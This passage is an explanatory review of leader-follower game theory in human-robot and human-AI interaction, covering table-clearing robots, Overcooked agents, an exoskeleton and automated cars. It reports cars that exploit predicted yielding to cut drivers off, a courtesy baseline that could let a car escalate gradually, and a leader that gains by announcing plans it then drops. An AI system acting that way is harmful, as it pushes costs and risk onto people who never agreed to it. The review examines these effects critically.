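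Crandall and colleagues then let the players exchange messages from a fixed list before each round, and built a version called S# that could send and respond to them. In the final study, with 66 people and three games, these non-binding messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. They probably helped because a person can rarely infer a reaction rule from a few rounds of play. Without an explanation, a program that punishes selfish moves may look the same as one that is simply hostile.

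S# usually carried out the plans it proposed, while many people broke some of their promises or abandoned cooperation once they had established it. Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than pairs of people. Crandall and colleagues estimated that people would have done nearly as well if they had kept their word and kept cooperating.

These results provide little evidence about whether leading or following worked better with people, because S# could switch between the two and the study tested the algorithm as a whole. The interface also hid who the partner was, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. People might treat a partner differently if they know it's a program.

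### Language models as partners

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment that told participants what they were playing against. Participants played ten rounds and exchanged messages with their partner before each choice. They cooperated with language-model agents designed to act fairly about as often as with other people, but significantly less with selfish agents and with agents that cooperated almost every time.

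The result for the highly cooperative agents suggests that people don't necessarily cooperate with an agent that always accommodates them. But participants met a new partner in every round, so they couldn't teach an agent, test its commitment or build a convention with it. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an agent's apparent character on first meeting, not who would adapt to whom over a longer relationship.

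### Assigned goals and short sessions

In the cursor games, the experimenters gave each participant a cost function to minimise, and the predictions assume that participants cared only about minimising it. Chasnov and colleagues paid everyone $2, however small they kept the rectangle. Participants evidently followed the instructions, but the experiment doesn't show what people would do when the outcome matters to them.

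Because the machine's number and cost were hidden, people also couldn't resent it for taking more, as followers apparently resented leaders in the quantity games between volunteers. A participant in the third cursor experiment saw only a rectangle that was harder to shrink than before. People who knew that the machine was steering them might have resisted. In a survey, the median rating of how frustrating the task was fell on the low side of the scale. But Chasnov and colleagues combined the answers from all the experiments, so the survey can't show whether the people whom the machine steered were more frustrated than those who led.

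Each session lasted only 10 to 14 minutes, and most participants controlled a single number. Isa and colleagues let people control up to two numbers, a simulated person up to 64, and the machine up to 128. The simulated person always adjusted in the direction that lowered their cost, which real people may not manage in harder tasks. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games and report that how well people respond depends heavily on how complex the game is.

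The speed effect also requires a partner who adapts at a different rate from the person. When two people play games of movement and effort against each other, the experiment does not make either one adapt faster. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) found that such pairs mostly reached Nash equilibria, whereas one person playing both roles, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions.

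Outside the laboratory, a machine isn't given a formula for the person's cost. The machine in the third cursor experiment didn't need one because it only had to measure its own cost, but a machine meant to help someone has to find out what that person wants. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* tested a robot that assisted 20 people with wrist movements and estimated each person's cost from how they moved. For a representative participant, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds, which is fast enough to be useful. However, the estimate describes how the person moves while the robot is assisting them, which may differ from what they would want if the robot behaved differently.

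## Shared-task studies with robots and game-playing agents

Partners in a shared task, such as clearing a table or serving a dish, have one goal, whereas the experimenters in the cursor games gave the person and the machine separate cost functions. The person may still lack information about the agent, as with HERB's sensor. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models an early example, in which a robot leads a person who shares its goal but misjudges its abilities.

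### A robot that fails on purpose

In their task, a person and a robot clear the same table several times. The person can put two cups in a blue bin, move the bins, or empty a bottle of water. The robot can stay idle or put one or both of two bottles in a red bin. It has two weaknesses that a newcomer doesn't know about. It can't locate a green bin, so when it reaches for a bottle it may push the green bin into the blue one and knock the cups off the table. Its motors are also too weak to lift the far bottle when that bottle is full. The payoff to both partners is the number of objects that end up in the bins:

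| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Takes both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot moves first by choosing a row, and the person replies with the column that seems best to them. The robot's program contains the true payoffs, but the person starts with mistaken beliefs about them and clears the cups. A teammate who already knew the payoffs would empty the bottle as soon as the robot went for both, and the pair would get a payoff of 4.

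In the model, each time the robot plays a row, the person learns all the payoffs in that row with probability `α` and otherwise learns nothing. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this partial adaptation because the person learns nothing about the other rows. Someone who has seen the cups fall will move a bin next time but still has no reason to empty the bottle.

The person learns only after replying, so the robot has to accept a poor result first. The next table gives the expected payoffs, calculated from the model, if `α` is 0.9 and the robot repeats one action. By the third round, the chance that the person has learned the row is 0.99, because they have had two chances to learn it.

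| Repeated action | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total, two rounds | Total, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Takes the near bottle | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 3.8 | 6.78 |
| Takes both bottles | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 3.6 | 7.56 |

If the pair has only two rounds together, the robot should stay idle for any `α` below 1. With three rounds, it should go for both bottles and fail in front of the person. The failure is useful only because it teaches the person something. In another version of the model, the person learns from seeing the robot's choice, before responding to it. Going for both bottles then averages 3.6 even in a single round, so a timely warning could replace the failure.

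### Why the robot should not teach in stages

Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that if the robot can tell whether the person has learned, it is never optimal to start with the easier lesson, the near bottle, and go on to both bottles later. Once the person has learned a row, the best policy is to repeat the best row learned so far until the task ends.

The proof works backwards from the last switch. Suppose the robot has taught one row and later switches to a better row that the person doesn't yet know. The switch lowers the payoff at first, then raises it in the remaining rounds if the person learns. Switching earlier leaves more rounds to recover the loss. So if switching is worthwhile late in the task, it would have been worthwhile earlier, and the robot should have started with the better row.

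A robot should still switch sometimes. Suppose the person has already learned about the near bottle and five rounds remain. Going for the near bottle every time earns 15. If the robot instead tries for both bottles once, and returns to the near bottle if the person doesn't learn, it gets 0 in the first round and averages 3.9 in each of the other four rounds, for a total of 15.6. The robot should therefore switch, but a robot that had planned well would have gone for both bottles from the beginning.

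The result depends on the assumption that people who see a robot action learn only about that action's row in the payoff table. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that an action may also change what people believe about the robot's other actions. If seeing the cups fall also made people wary of the robot's lifting, starting with the near bottle could make sense.

The result also makes planning easier, because the computation grows only in proportion to the number of robot actions times the number of rounds. If the robot has to infer what the person has learned from later behaviour, it must track whether each action is untried, possibly learned or learned, which gives 59,049 combinations for ten actions.

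### The table-clearing experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model with 60 people from a university campus, who each cleared the table three times. The rival policy assumed complete adaptation, meaning that a person who learns anything learns every row at once. On that assumption, the robot can teach the person about the full bottle by taking the near one. It therefore took the near bottle in the first round and went for both in the next two, while the partial-adaptation robot went for both every time. (This describes the versions in which the robot had to infer what people had learned.)

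If people learn exactly as the partial-adaptation model assumes, the rival policy averages 4.6 over three rounds and the better policy averages 7.56, which is 64% higher. The measured advantage was 42%. It was 52% in other versions, where the experimenter asked participants after each round what they would do next and told the program whether they had learned.

People were more resourceful than the model predicted. Of the ten people who worked with the rival robot without the questions, four emptied the bottle in the second round although they hadn't seen the robot fail to lift it. Two of them said there was enough time to do it.

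The questions themselves made no significant difference to the team's reward, perhaps because the robot gains little from knowing that the person missed the first lesson. It should then stay idle for the last two rounds, but this raises the expected total only from 7.56 to 7.60.

Nikolaidis and colleagues had set `α` to 0.9, but only 73% of people in the partial-adaptation group gave the right reply in the second round, apparently eight out of eleven. If the true rate were 0.9, eight or fewer would succeed about 9% of the time, so we can't tell from the experiment how far off the assumption was. Going for both bottles would have been the right choice for the robot at either rate. With an `α` of 0.73, it averages 6.63 over three rounds, compared with 6 for staying idle, and it remains the best action to repeat as long as `α` is above about 0.63.

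When the robot failed to lift the bottle, the experimenter also helped participants by telling them that its motors had exceeded their limits and explaining how torque depends on distance and force. The learning rate therefore partly measures how good this explanation was. No group was simply told to empty the bottle beforehand, which would presumably have made the deliberate failure unnecessary.

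The robot led under both policies, so the experiment shows the benefit of correctly predicting how a follower learns but doesn't compare leading with following. In simulations with random payoff tables, this benefit shrank as the task got longer, because the simulated people eventually learned the payoffs under either policy.

### Fitting in with people or influencing them

Much of the later research uses *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a cramped kitchen. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, turned it into a test for agents that work with people. They built a program that imitated human play and trained an agent to perform as well as possible alongside it. The imitation has a fixed policy, so the agent acts as a follower, learning a best response to the way people already play.

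In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) treated human behaviour as something an agent could change. To steer a partner who plays poorly towards a better strategy, they trained agents on recordings of people playing together. Such an agent is closer to a leader, because its training accounts for how the person will react.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, argue that training with fixed partners leaves an agent unprepared for people, who adjust to the agent. In their version of *Overcooked*, a divider splits the kitchen, and each salad needs one ingredient from each side. The cooks can't talk, and they have 40 time steps to deliver one dish. The basic setting has three recipes with equal payoffs, so it is a pure coordination game in which no recipe stands out.

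Two adaptive agents trained together develop habits that other partners don't share. In the study, jointly trained agents always succeeded with their training partners but only 19% of the time with agents from other training runs.

NestRL avoids this by training one level of agents at a time. The bottom level consists of hand-written programs that each make a single recipe, whatever their partner does. Agents at the next level train with these programs and learn to wait, see which recipe the partner is making, and join in. Biswas and colleagues then freeze these followers and train the final agent with them. The final agent faces a leader's problem, because its first actions affect which recipe its partner chooses.

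### Who commits first in simulated kitchens

Biswas and colleagues tested the NestRL agent in games with simulated followers that it hadn't met in training. When the follower could make every recipe, the agent committed to a recipe first in 79.6% of episodes. In a second setting, with six recipes of which each follower could make only two, it committed first in 88.1%. Committing means picking up an ingredient of the recipe that later reaches the plate, so the researchers can identify the moment only afterwards. They leave out episodes in which no recipe reached the plate.

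They also trained five agent designs in both ways, first with fixed partners and then with adaptive followers. The designs differ mainly in how the program represents its partner. The table shows how often each agent committed first, and how often the pair succeeded, in games with new followers:

| Design | Commits first, trained with fixed partners | Success | Commits first, trained with followers | Success |
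|---|---|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | 45% | 63% | 80% | 82% |
| Generalist | 24% | 53% | 92% | 87% |
| LIAM | 46% | 50% | 73% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 23% | 35% | 94% | 92% |
| LILI | 38% | 44% | 76% | 68% |

Training with fixed partners rewards an agent for waiting to see what its partner does. When such an agent is paired with a follower that also waits, the two hesitate or pursue different recipes. In all five designs, training with followers made the agent go first more often and raised the pair's success rate.

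Within the NestRL agent's episodes, however, who went first made no significant difference, as the theory of pure coordination games predicts. The pair succeeded in 88.7% of episodes when the agent led and 83.1% when it followed.

When the partner's abilities were hidden, the agent tested them by first picking up an ingredient and watching what happened. Followers that could use the ingredient picked up one of their own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those that couldn't. If the first ingredient was unsuitable, the agent switched to a suitable one in 61% of cases. In 97.5% of the episodes in which it put an ingredient on the plate, it first waited for the partner to handle something suitable. So although the agent "committed" first in 88.1% of episodes, it usually delayed its irreversible move until it had seen the partner's response, unlike a Stackelberg leader.

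Biswas and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-6.1, which had no training in the game and chose among simple actions such as chopping an ingredient. It succeeded in 89% of episodes when the partner could make every recipe, compared with 82% for NestRL. When the partner's abilities were hidden, it succeeded in 33%, compared with 77% for NestRL. Its success rate in that setting rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. Leading is apparently easy when the partner can follow any choice, but much harder when the leader has to discover the partner's abilities.

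The exact margins between agents are less reliable. An earlier version of *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reported 90% success for its own method with eight simulated partners and 0% for LIAM. In the later version, LIAM succeeds half the time even when it has trained only with fixed partners.

### NestRL with human partners

The study with people is much smaller. Each of 25 online participants played ten episodes with the NestRL agent and ten with PACE, a rival method that trains with fixed partners. Pairs delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. (One of the simulated commit-first rates is also 79.6%, by coincidence.) The difference is statistically significant but varied between people. Its reported size suggests that about three in ten participants did better with PACE.

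Biswas and colleagues don't report who committed first in these games. People did better with NestRL, which leads simulated followers, but it may not have led the human participants. Deliveries with NestRL increased over the five episodes of a round, while those with PACE stayed flat, but the improvement could have come from either the person or the agent adapting. Participants rated NestRL as significantly more adaptive than PACE (4.42 against 2.56 on a seven-point scale), but their ratings of how proactive the agents were did not differ significantly. If NestRL was leading, participants seem to have noticed that less than its adapting to them.

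### When both partners adapt at once

One cook can wait to see which vegetable the other picks up, but two partners pushing on the same object both affect it from the start. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* studies this situation with 30 people wearing a robotic exoskeleton on one wrist. They bent the wrist up and down to follow a moving target on a screen, while the exoskeleton carried a 1 kg load and could add its own torque (turning force).

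The program assumes that the person wants to track the target accurately with little effort. The robot's cost includes the tracking error, its own effort and the person's effort. An assistance setting `s`, between 0 and 1, shifts the weight between the two kinds of effort:

```
robot's cost, summed over time =
    tracking error + (1.5 − s) × (robot's torque)² + (0.5 + s) × (person's torque)²
```

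The controller updates its estimate of the person's cost function 100 times a second, using the last quarter of a second of movement. Each time, it calculates a Nash equilibrium for the next 1.5 seconds and applies only the first step of the robot's part, without either partner committing to a movement.

A simplified, made-up version shows what the setting does. Suppose the person and the robot together need to supply 1 unit of torque. The cost to each is three times the square of any shortfall, plus the square of their own torque, which for the robot is multiplied by `1.5 − s`. The Nash equilibrium is then:

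| Setting | Person's torque | Robot's torque |
|---|---|---|
| `s` = 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| `s` = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| `s` = 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The person does less as `s` rises because the robot's cost function penalizes the robot's own effort less. That cost function can omit the person's effort here, since a Nash player treats the other player's effort as fixed. The person's effort does matter in the real task, because the person will react to any tracking error the robot leaves uncorrected.

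Twenty of the participants tried four settings. As the setting rose, they applied less torque and the robot applied more, with no reliable change in position error. People kept doing some of the work themselves. Those who contributed more than average at one setting below 1 tended to do so at the other settings below 1. This pattern disappeared at 1, and people behaved more alike as the robot took over more of the work.

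Neither the person nor the exoskeleton leads from moment to moment, but whoever chooses the exoskeleton's setting has some of a leader's influence. The setting determines how the exoskeleton will respond, and the person settles into a level of effort that suits it. In the cursor game, the machine that led by a reaction rule had the same kind of influence, but it found its own rule, whereas the experimenters chose the exoskeleton's settings.

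The study is weaker evidence that people calculate their movements as the program assumes. The program's predictions of the person's torque were off by about 0.3 newton metres on average, while holding the exoskeleton and its load level takes about 1.1 newton metres, based on the reported dimensions. The researchers cautiously call the stable patterns "apparent Nash equilibria".

### Team results and the person's own experience

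None of these experiments with people had the same agent lead in one condition and follow in another. Their results are therefore relative to quite different alternatives:

| Study | Compared with | Joint result | Person's effort or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | A leading robot with a worse model of learning | Reward 42% and 52% higher | Not reported |
| Biswas and colleagues | An agent trained with fixed partners | 79.6% of dishes delivered, against 52.0% | Effort rated 5.60 against 6.78 out of 7; frustration 4.32 against 6.24 |
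| *Model predictive game control* | No assistance | Smaller tracking errors | Less torque and muscle activity; satisfaction not reported |

The *Overcooked* ratings are the only direct evidence of how people felt, and they favour the NestRL agent. But participants earned a bonus for each round in which they delivered all five dishes, so the ratings may partly reflect frustration at failing, whoever led. The recipes also paid the same, so nobody had to give up one they preferred. A person who cared which salad they made might have disliked an agent that chose first.

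In the table-clearing task, the reward counts objects in the bins but not the person's work. To reach the payoff of 4, the person has to make up for the robot's weaknesses by moving a bin and emptying a bottle. If the effort of each chore outweighs the value of one object in the bins, the person would be better off with an idle robot, even though the team's score doubles.

The exoskeleton study measures physical effort, but almost any motor that helped carry the load would reduce that effort. Less effort is also not always what the person needs. A patient recovering the use of a wrist may benefit from doing more of the work, and the researchers suggest starting with strong assistance and gradually reducing it.

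## Driving studies in which an automated car leads human drivers

Unlike people who clear a table with a robot, a driver who has to brake for a merging automated car has not agreed to work with it and may not even know that it is automated. The driver and the car both benefit from avoiding a crash, but each does better by going first. Driving is therefore a mixed-motive game like Game B, except that a mismatch can injure someone.

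### How the car plans around the driver's reply

Automated cars traditionally predicted where other drivers were heading and stayed out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that also takes into account how its own movements will change what a driver does. Write `x` for the current positions and speeds, `u_R` for the car's planned steering and acceleration, `u_H` for the driver's, and `R_R` and `R_H` for their payoffs:

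```
driver:  u_H*(u_R) is the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)
car:     choose the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))
```

This is the Stackelberg formula with the car as leader. The car adjusts its plan to raise its predicted payoff, carries out its first step, observes what the driver did, and starts again.

Here is a merge with invented numbers, given as costs, so lower is better:

| Car's plan | Driver's best response | Driver's cost | Car's cost after that response | Car's cost if the driver kept speed |
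|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead, small gap | Brakes hard | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| Merge ahead, large gap | Eases off | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Merge behind | Keeps speed | 1 | 7 | 7 |

A car that assumes the driver will keep the same speed uses the last column and merges behind. A car that predicts the driver's response takes the small gap, which lowers the car's cost from 7 to 2 and raises the driver's from 1 to 7. The driver brakes because a near-crash would be even worse.

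Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives two reasons for not solving the full game, in which the driver would also try to influence the car. It is too hard to compute with continuous steering and speed, and people tend not to play Nash equilibria in everyday tasks. Even the simpler problem has too many possible plans to check one by one, so the car calculates how the driver's best response shifts when its own plan changes slightly. For a single number each:

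```
slope of u_H* = − (∂²R_H / ∂u_H ∂u_R) / (∂²R_H / ∂u_H²)
```

This follows because `∂R_H/∂u_H` is zero at the driver's best response and must stay zero as the plan changes. Suppose a driver wants to travel at 20 metres per second but also to match the speed `r` of the car ahead, with payoff `−(h − 20)² − (h − r)²` for a speed of `h`. The slope of the driver's best response is then 1/2, so the car can slow the driver by 2 metres per second by slowing down by 4.

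The car also needs the human driver's reward function, `R_H`. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, models it as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edge of the road. The weights are estimated from people's behaviour in a driving simulator, on the assumption that drivers choose actions with higher reward more often, much as in logit response.

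### What the car did and how people responded

The optimisation in Sadigh and colleagues' study produced behaviour that looks like signalling, although they hadn't programmed any signals. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to move them into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the driver would go first, which shows that influencing a driver can also favour them.

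They also tested the car with people driving in a simulator, and concluded that it could change their driving as intended. But a change in a driver's speed or position shows only that the car influenced the driver, so a driver who brakes in alarm counts as a success just as much as one who is happy to make room.

The calculation also assumes that the driver responds to the car's whole planned path, although the driver sees only how the car has moved so far. The car plans like a Stackelberg leader, but it replans at every step and can abandon a merge it has started, so a driver who expects it to back down has reason to hold their speed.

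A driver may also fail to respond because they haven't noticed the car. In the invented merge, the car should take the small gap only if the chance that the driver hasn't noticed it is below about 11%. Above 75%, it should merge behind. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car estimated a driver's attention and driving style during the encounter. It could probe the driver, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it could go through, and this gave much better estimates than watching passively.

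### Charging the car for the inconvenience it causes

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, object that cars designed this way have become aggressive. Conservative cars could get away with selfish objectives because they always made way. A car that predicts how people will yield can use those predictions to cut them off. (Anca Dragan worked on both designs, so the criticism comes partly from within the same group.)

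Their remedy adds a courtesy term to the car's cost:

```
car's total cost = car's own cost
                   + λ × max(0, driver's cost under the plan − driver's cost in a baseline)
```

The number `λ` sets how much the driver's inconvenience counts. In the invented merge, take the baseline to be an undisturbed drive, which costs the driver 1. The added costs are then 6 for the small gap, 2 for the large gap and 0 for merging behind:

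| Weight `λ` | Small gap | Large gap | Merge behind | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | Small gap |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 | Large gap |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 7 | Merge behind |

The car's choice of plan changes at weights of 0.5 and 1.5. With a weight of 1, the car picks the plan with the lowest combined cost. With a weight of 2, it adds 3 to its own cost to reduce the driver's by 2, which might be considered excessive.

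Sun and colleagues' simulations show the same progression. As the weight rose, the car left a larger gap when it merged, and the simulated driver braked less. At a slightly higher initial speed, the courteous car merged behind the human driver instead. When turning left across traffic, it waited in the middle of the intersection rather than forcing the other driver to brake.

An automated car's courtesy to one driver can inconvenience someone else. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane, so it had to use the oncoming lane to get past. When courtesy to the oncoming driver was weighted heavily enough, the automated car reversed to stop the car behind from pulling out, so that the oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. Its objective included no courtesy towards the car behind.

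### What the driver's cost is compared with

Sun and colleagues consider three baselines for the driver:

- The automated car isn't there.
- The automated car does whatever is best for the driver.
- The automated car keeps doing what it was doing.

The choice of baseline made no difference in the merges, because under all three the driver would have carried on undisturbed. It did matter when a driver wanted to turn right and an automated car was coming from their left. Under the first two baselines, the car slowed down and let the driver turn. Under the third, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car went first with no courtesy cost.

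Sun and colleagues subtract a baseline from the driver's cost because a car that counted the entire cost, including inconvenience it didn't cause, might be too cautious. But with the second baseline, the subtraction can't change what the car does. No plan can leave the driver better off than a car that does everything for them, so the `max` has no effect and the subtraction lowers the cost of every plan by the same amount. The same is usually true of the first baseline, because the driver rarely gains from the car's presence.

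The third baseline does make the car less cautious, but it also allows the car's earlier behaviour to make its later behaviour count as harmless. Suppose that in the invented merge the automated car has already sped up, and the driver would have to ease off at a cost of 3 if it continued. The large gap now adds nothing to the driver's cost, so the car will never merge behind, however high the weight. Because the car updates this baseline at every step, it could in principle speed up gradually, with each increase appearing harmless.

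An automated car can also inconvenience a driver by travelling slowly in front of them. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) measures courtesy in this case by the difference between the driver's speed and the speed limit, assuming that drivers would travel at the limit if nothing were in front of them.

### How much weight drivers give to each other

Sun and colleagues tested whether human drivers are courteous by fitting cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway and testing them on another 53. The function with a courtesy term reproduced the drivers' paths more closely than the one without it. This is evidence that drivers behave as if they care about the person behind, but the better fit may partly reflect self-protection, since a larger gap also protects the merging driver.

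Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated this concern for each driver separately. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the balance between one's own reward and another person's as an angle `φ`:

```
driver's payoff = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward
```

An angle of 0° means pure self-interest, and 45° gives both rewards equal weight. In the invented merge, a driver who eases off to offer the large gap lowers their own reward by 2 and raises the merging car's by 3. The driver should offer it only if `3 sin(φ)` exceeds `2 cos(φ)`, which requires an angle above about 34°.

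Schwarting and colleagues' program infers the angle from how a driver moves. It then predicts what both cars will do by computing a Nash equilibrium, so it isn't a Stackelberg model. In tests on recorded motorway traffic, using the estimated angles reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%.

Accurately predicting that a driver will give way doesn't explain why they do. A driver may open a gap out of timidity or generosity, and a car that can identify drivers who yield could choose to merge in front of them more often. If a driver yields out of timidity, the car would be taking advantage of their fear.

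In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested six settings for how selfish an automated car was, with 21 participants. The car and a human driver each had to move into the other's lane on a simulated two-lane road. Both merged faster when the setting balanced their rewards. Taking the driver's reward into account therefore didn't slow the car down, probably because each needed the other to make room. That may not apply to a merge where only the automated car needs to change lanes.

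### When both cars take themselves to be the leader

The designs of 2016 to 2019 left open what happens if the other vehicle also plans as a leader. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* tested this with two automated cars, one-tenth of normal size, approaching an intersection from different directions. There were no human drivers. The physical cars behaved as follows:

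| Controllers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Both compute a Nash equilibrium, equal starting positions | Both stop and stay stopped |
| One leader, one follower, equal starting positions | The leader goes and the follower yields |
| Two leaders | They collide |
| Two followers | Both stop |

When both cars plan as leaders, each predicts that the other will respond by yielding. Replanning 100 times a second doesn't necessarily correct this error, because each car can keep predicting that the other is about to brake until it is too late to stop.

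The paper reports that one of the two leaders yielded safely in computer simulation, and attributes the physical collision to errors in sensing position and speed. But it gives the minimum distance between the simulated cars' centres as 2.3 centimetres. Cars of this size are roughly 40 centimetres long, so they would have overlapped. The simulation may have contained the same collision, in which case better sensors alone wouldn't solve the problem.

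The designated leader also didn't always go first. When the other car had no game-theoretic controller and held a constant speed whatever happened, the leader adapted by yielding, because its predicted collision cost was too high. A human driver could get the same result by refusing to slow down.

Two followers are clearly a safer mismatch than two leaders. If going first instead of yielding gains 5 points and a collision loses 1,000 (invented numbers again), a car that can't reverse its decision should go first only if the chance that the other also goes is below about 0.5%. But a car that always yields when unsure may wait a long time. In the tests, both the follower and the Nash controller stayed stopped even after an approaching car had braked, whereas the leader started moving. The earlier theory of how partners settle their roles assumed that they understood each other's options, but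 strangers at an intersection have only seconds to work those out.

### Leader-follower order among many cars

*TSC* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has each car decide which of its neighbours to treat as leaders, because with many cars a single ranking of them all would be slow to compute and would keep changing. During training, the program learns to predict which cars' paths will cross and which car should have priority. Each car then concentrates on the two neighbours with the highest priority over it. It treats a neighbour as a leader if the estimated probability that the neighbour has priority is sufficiently above one half. The training data leave out short loops, in which A waits for B, B for C and C for A.

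Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 8 cars on three road layouts and 20 on a fourth. They also removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The figures are approximately the percentage of time steps with a collision:

| Layout | Full method | Without the leader-follower part | With random priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloverleaf interchange | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
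| Skewed intersection | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.62 |
| Motorway merge | 0.03 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Bypass | 0.10 | 1.91 | 1.79 |

The leader-follower part made a large difference in the merge and on the bypass but very little at the skewed intersection. Even the full method is far from safe enough for a road. Each test lasted one simulated minute, or 1,200 time steps, so a collision rate of 0.99% means collisions in about 12 steps per test.

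All the cars ran the same program and trained to maximise their average reward, so they had no conflicting interests. Their shared training also made it likely that two cars would agree on which had priority. A human driver hasn't had that training and may judge priority differently, which could recreate the problem of two leaders.

### When a wrong model of the follower lowers the leader's cost

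Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) prove in *When the Correct Model Fails* that a leader such as an automated car can sometimes do better with a wrong model of how the follower will respond than with the correct one, if it revises its plan partway through.

In one of their numerical examples, the leader and follower both want to bring a quantity back to zero with little effort. The leader announces a plan for five steps, the follower responds to the whole plan, and the leader makes a new plan after three steps. The wrong model overestimates how willing the follower is to do the work. The first two columns below give the paper's results, and the others are calculated from its printed actions:

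| Leader's model | Leader's cost, first three steps | Leader's total cost | Leader's total if it had kept its first plan | Follower's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,443 | 1,494 | about 1,650 | about 1,990 |
| Wrong | 1,228 | 1,391 | about 1,920 | about 5,410 |

With the wrong model, the leader announces that it will do little, so the follower works much harder. The leader then drops the plan and does more of the work itself. If it had kept to the plan, it would have done better with the correct model. The wrong model helps because the follower believes a commitment that the leader doesn't keep. On the road, this would resemble a car that seems about to speed up, makes another driver brake hard, and then eases off.

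The leader's cost falls by about 7%, while the follower's rises to more than two and a half times what it was. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues examine only the leader's cost, so their comparison misses the follower's increase. The leader causes this increase by misjudging the follower, not by trying to exploit them.

In a second example, both players react to the current situation at each step, so the result doesn't depend on a broken announcement. The wrong model again makes the leader expect too much of the follower. The leader does almost nothing, the follower makes up for it, and the leader's cost falls from 347 to 299. A leader with the correct model would have gained from being equally passive throughout, but at each step it finds helping worthwhile.

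This isn't a reason to give cars wrong models. In 1,000 simulated encounters for each setting, with followers that tracked, ignored or avoided the leader, the correct model came closest to the best possible score on average. The wrong models usually scored much worse. But designers should be wary of judging a model of drivers by how well the car does, because a car may score well by leaving the effort to other people.

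### Which results involve human drivers

| Study | Who the automated car dealt with |
|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | Simulated drivers, and people in a driving simulator |
| Bansal and colleagues | 21 people in a driving simulator |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated drivers; recordings of people among other people |
| Schwarting and colleagues | Simulated drivers; recordings of people among other people |
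| *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation* | Another automated car, simulated and physical |
| Zhang, Xiong and colleagues | Simulated automated cars |
| Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues | A simulated follower |

Only the two studies with driving simulators let people respond to the automated car. The drivers in the recordings of real traffic were reacting to each other, so the recordings can't show whether they would have given way to an automated car.

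A simulator also removes the danger of a crash, which is the main reason for giving way. People might hold their speed in a simulator when they would brake on a road, or brake because they think the experimenter expects it. And these studies looked at single encounters, whereas people who meet the same kind of car every day could learn when it yields. If enough of them then hold their speed, the car's model will be outdated if it still predicts that they will yield.

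## Observation of deployed platforms and their users

Uber drivers use the same software every working day, so they have far more chance to learn how it reacts than someone who encounters an automated car once in a simulator. The software offers them rides and sets the fares, which it raises in areas where passengers outnumber available drivers. This is known as surge pricing, and some drivers have realised that they can trigger it by creating the shortage themselves.

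### Drivers who log off to raise the fare

Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, used interviews and forum posts to study how Uber drivers regain some control from the software. They describe drivers guessing how the software works, resisting it, switching and gaming it. A University of Warwick summary of the research describes drivers in one area agreeing on a forum to log off together, with one writing, "Guys stay logged off until surge". According to the news report *Not fare*, another driver asked why and was told, "Less supply high demand = surge".

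These drivers act as a Stackelberg leader. They withhold their cars because they foresee how the pricing algorithm will respond. They are also the slower side, since they stay offline while the algorithm adjusts the fare. This fits the theorem on update frequency, in which the side that adapts faster becomes the follower.

A made-up example shows what they could gain. Suppose 40 drivers work in an area, each can complete 2 rides an hour, and passengers request `120 − 4p` rides an hour at a fare of `p` pounds. The algorithm sets the fare at which requests equal the rides available:

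| Drivers online | Fare | Total fares per hour | Each online driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | £10.00 | £800 | £20 |
| 31 | £14.50 | £899 | £29 |
| 30 | £15.00 | £900 | £30 |

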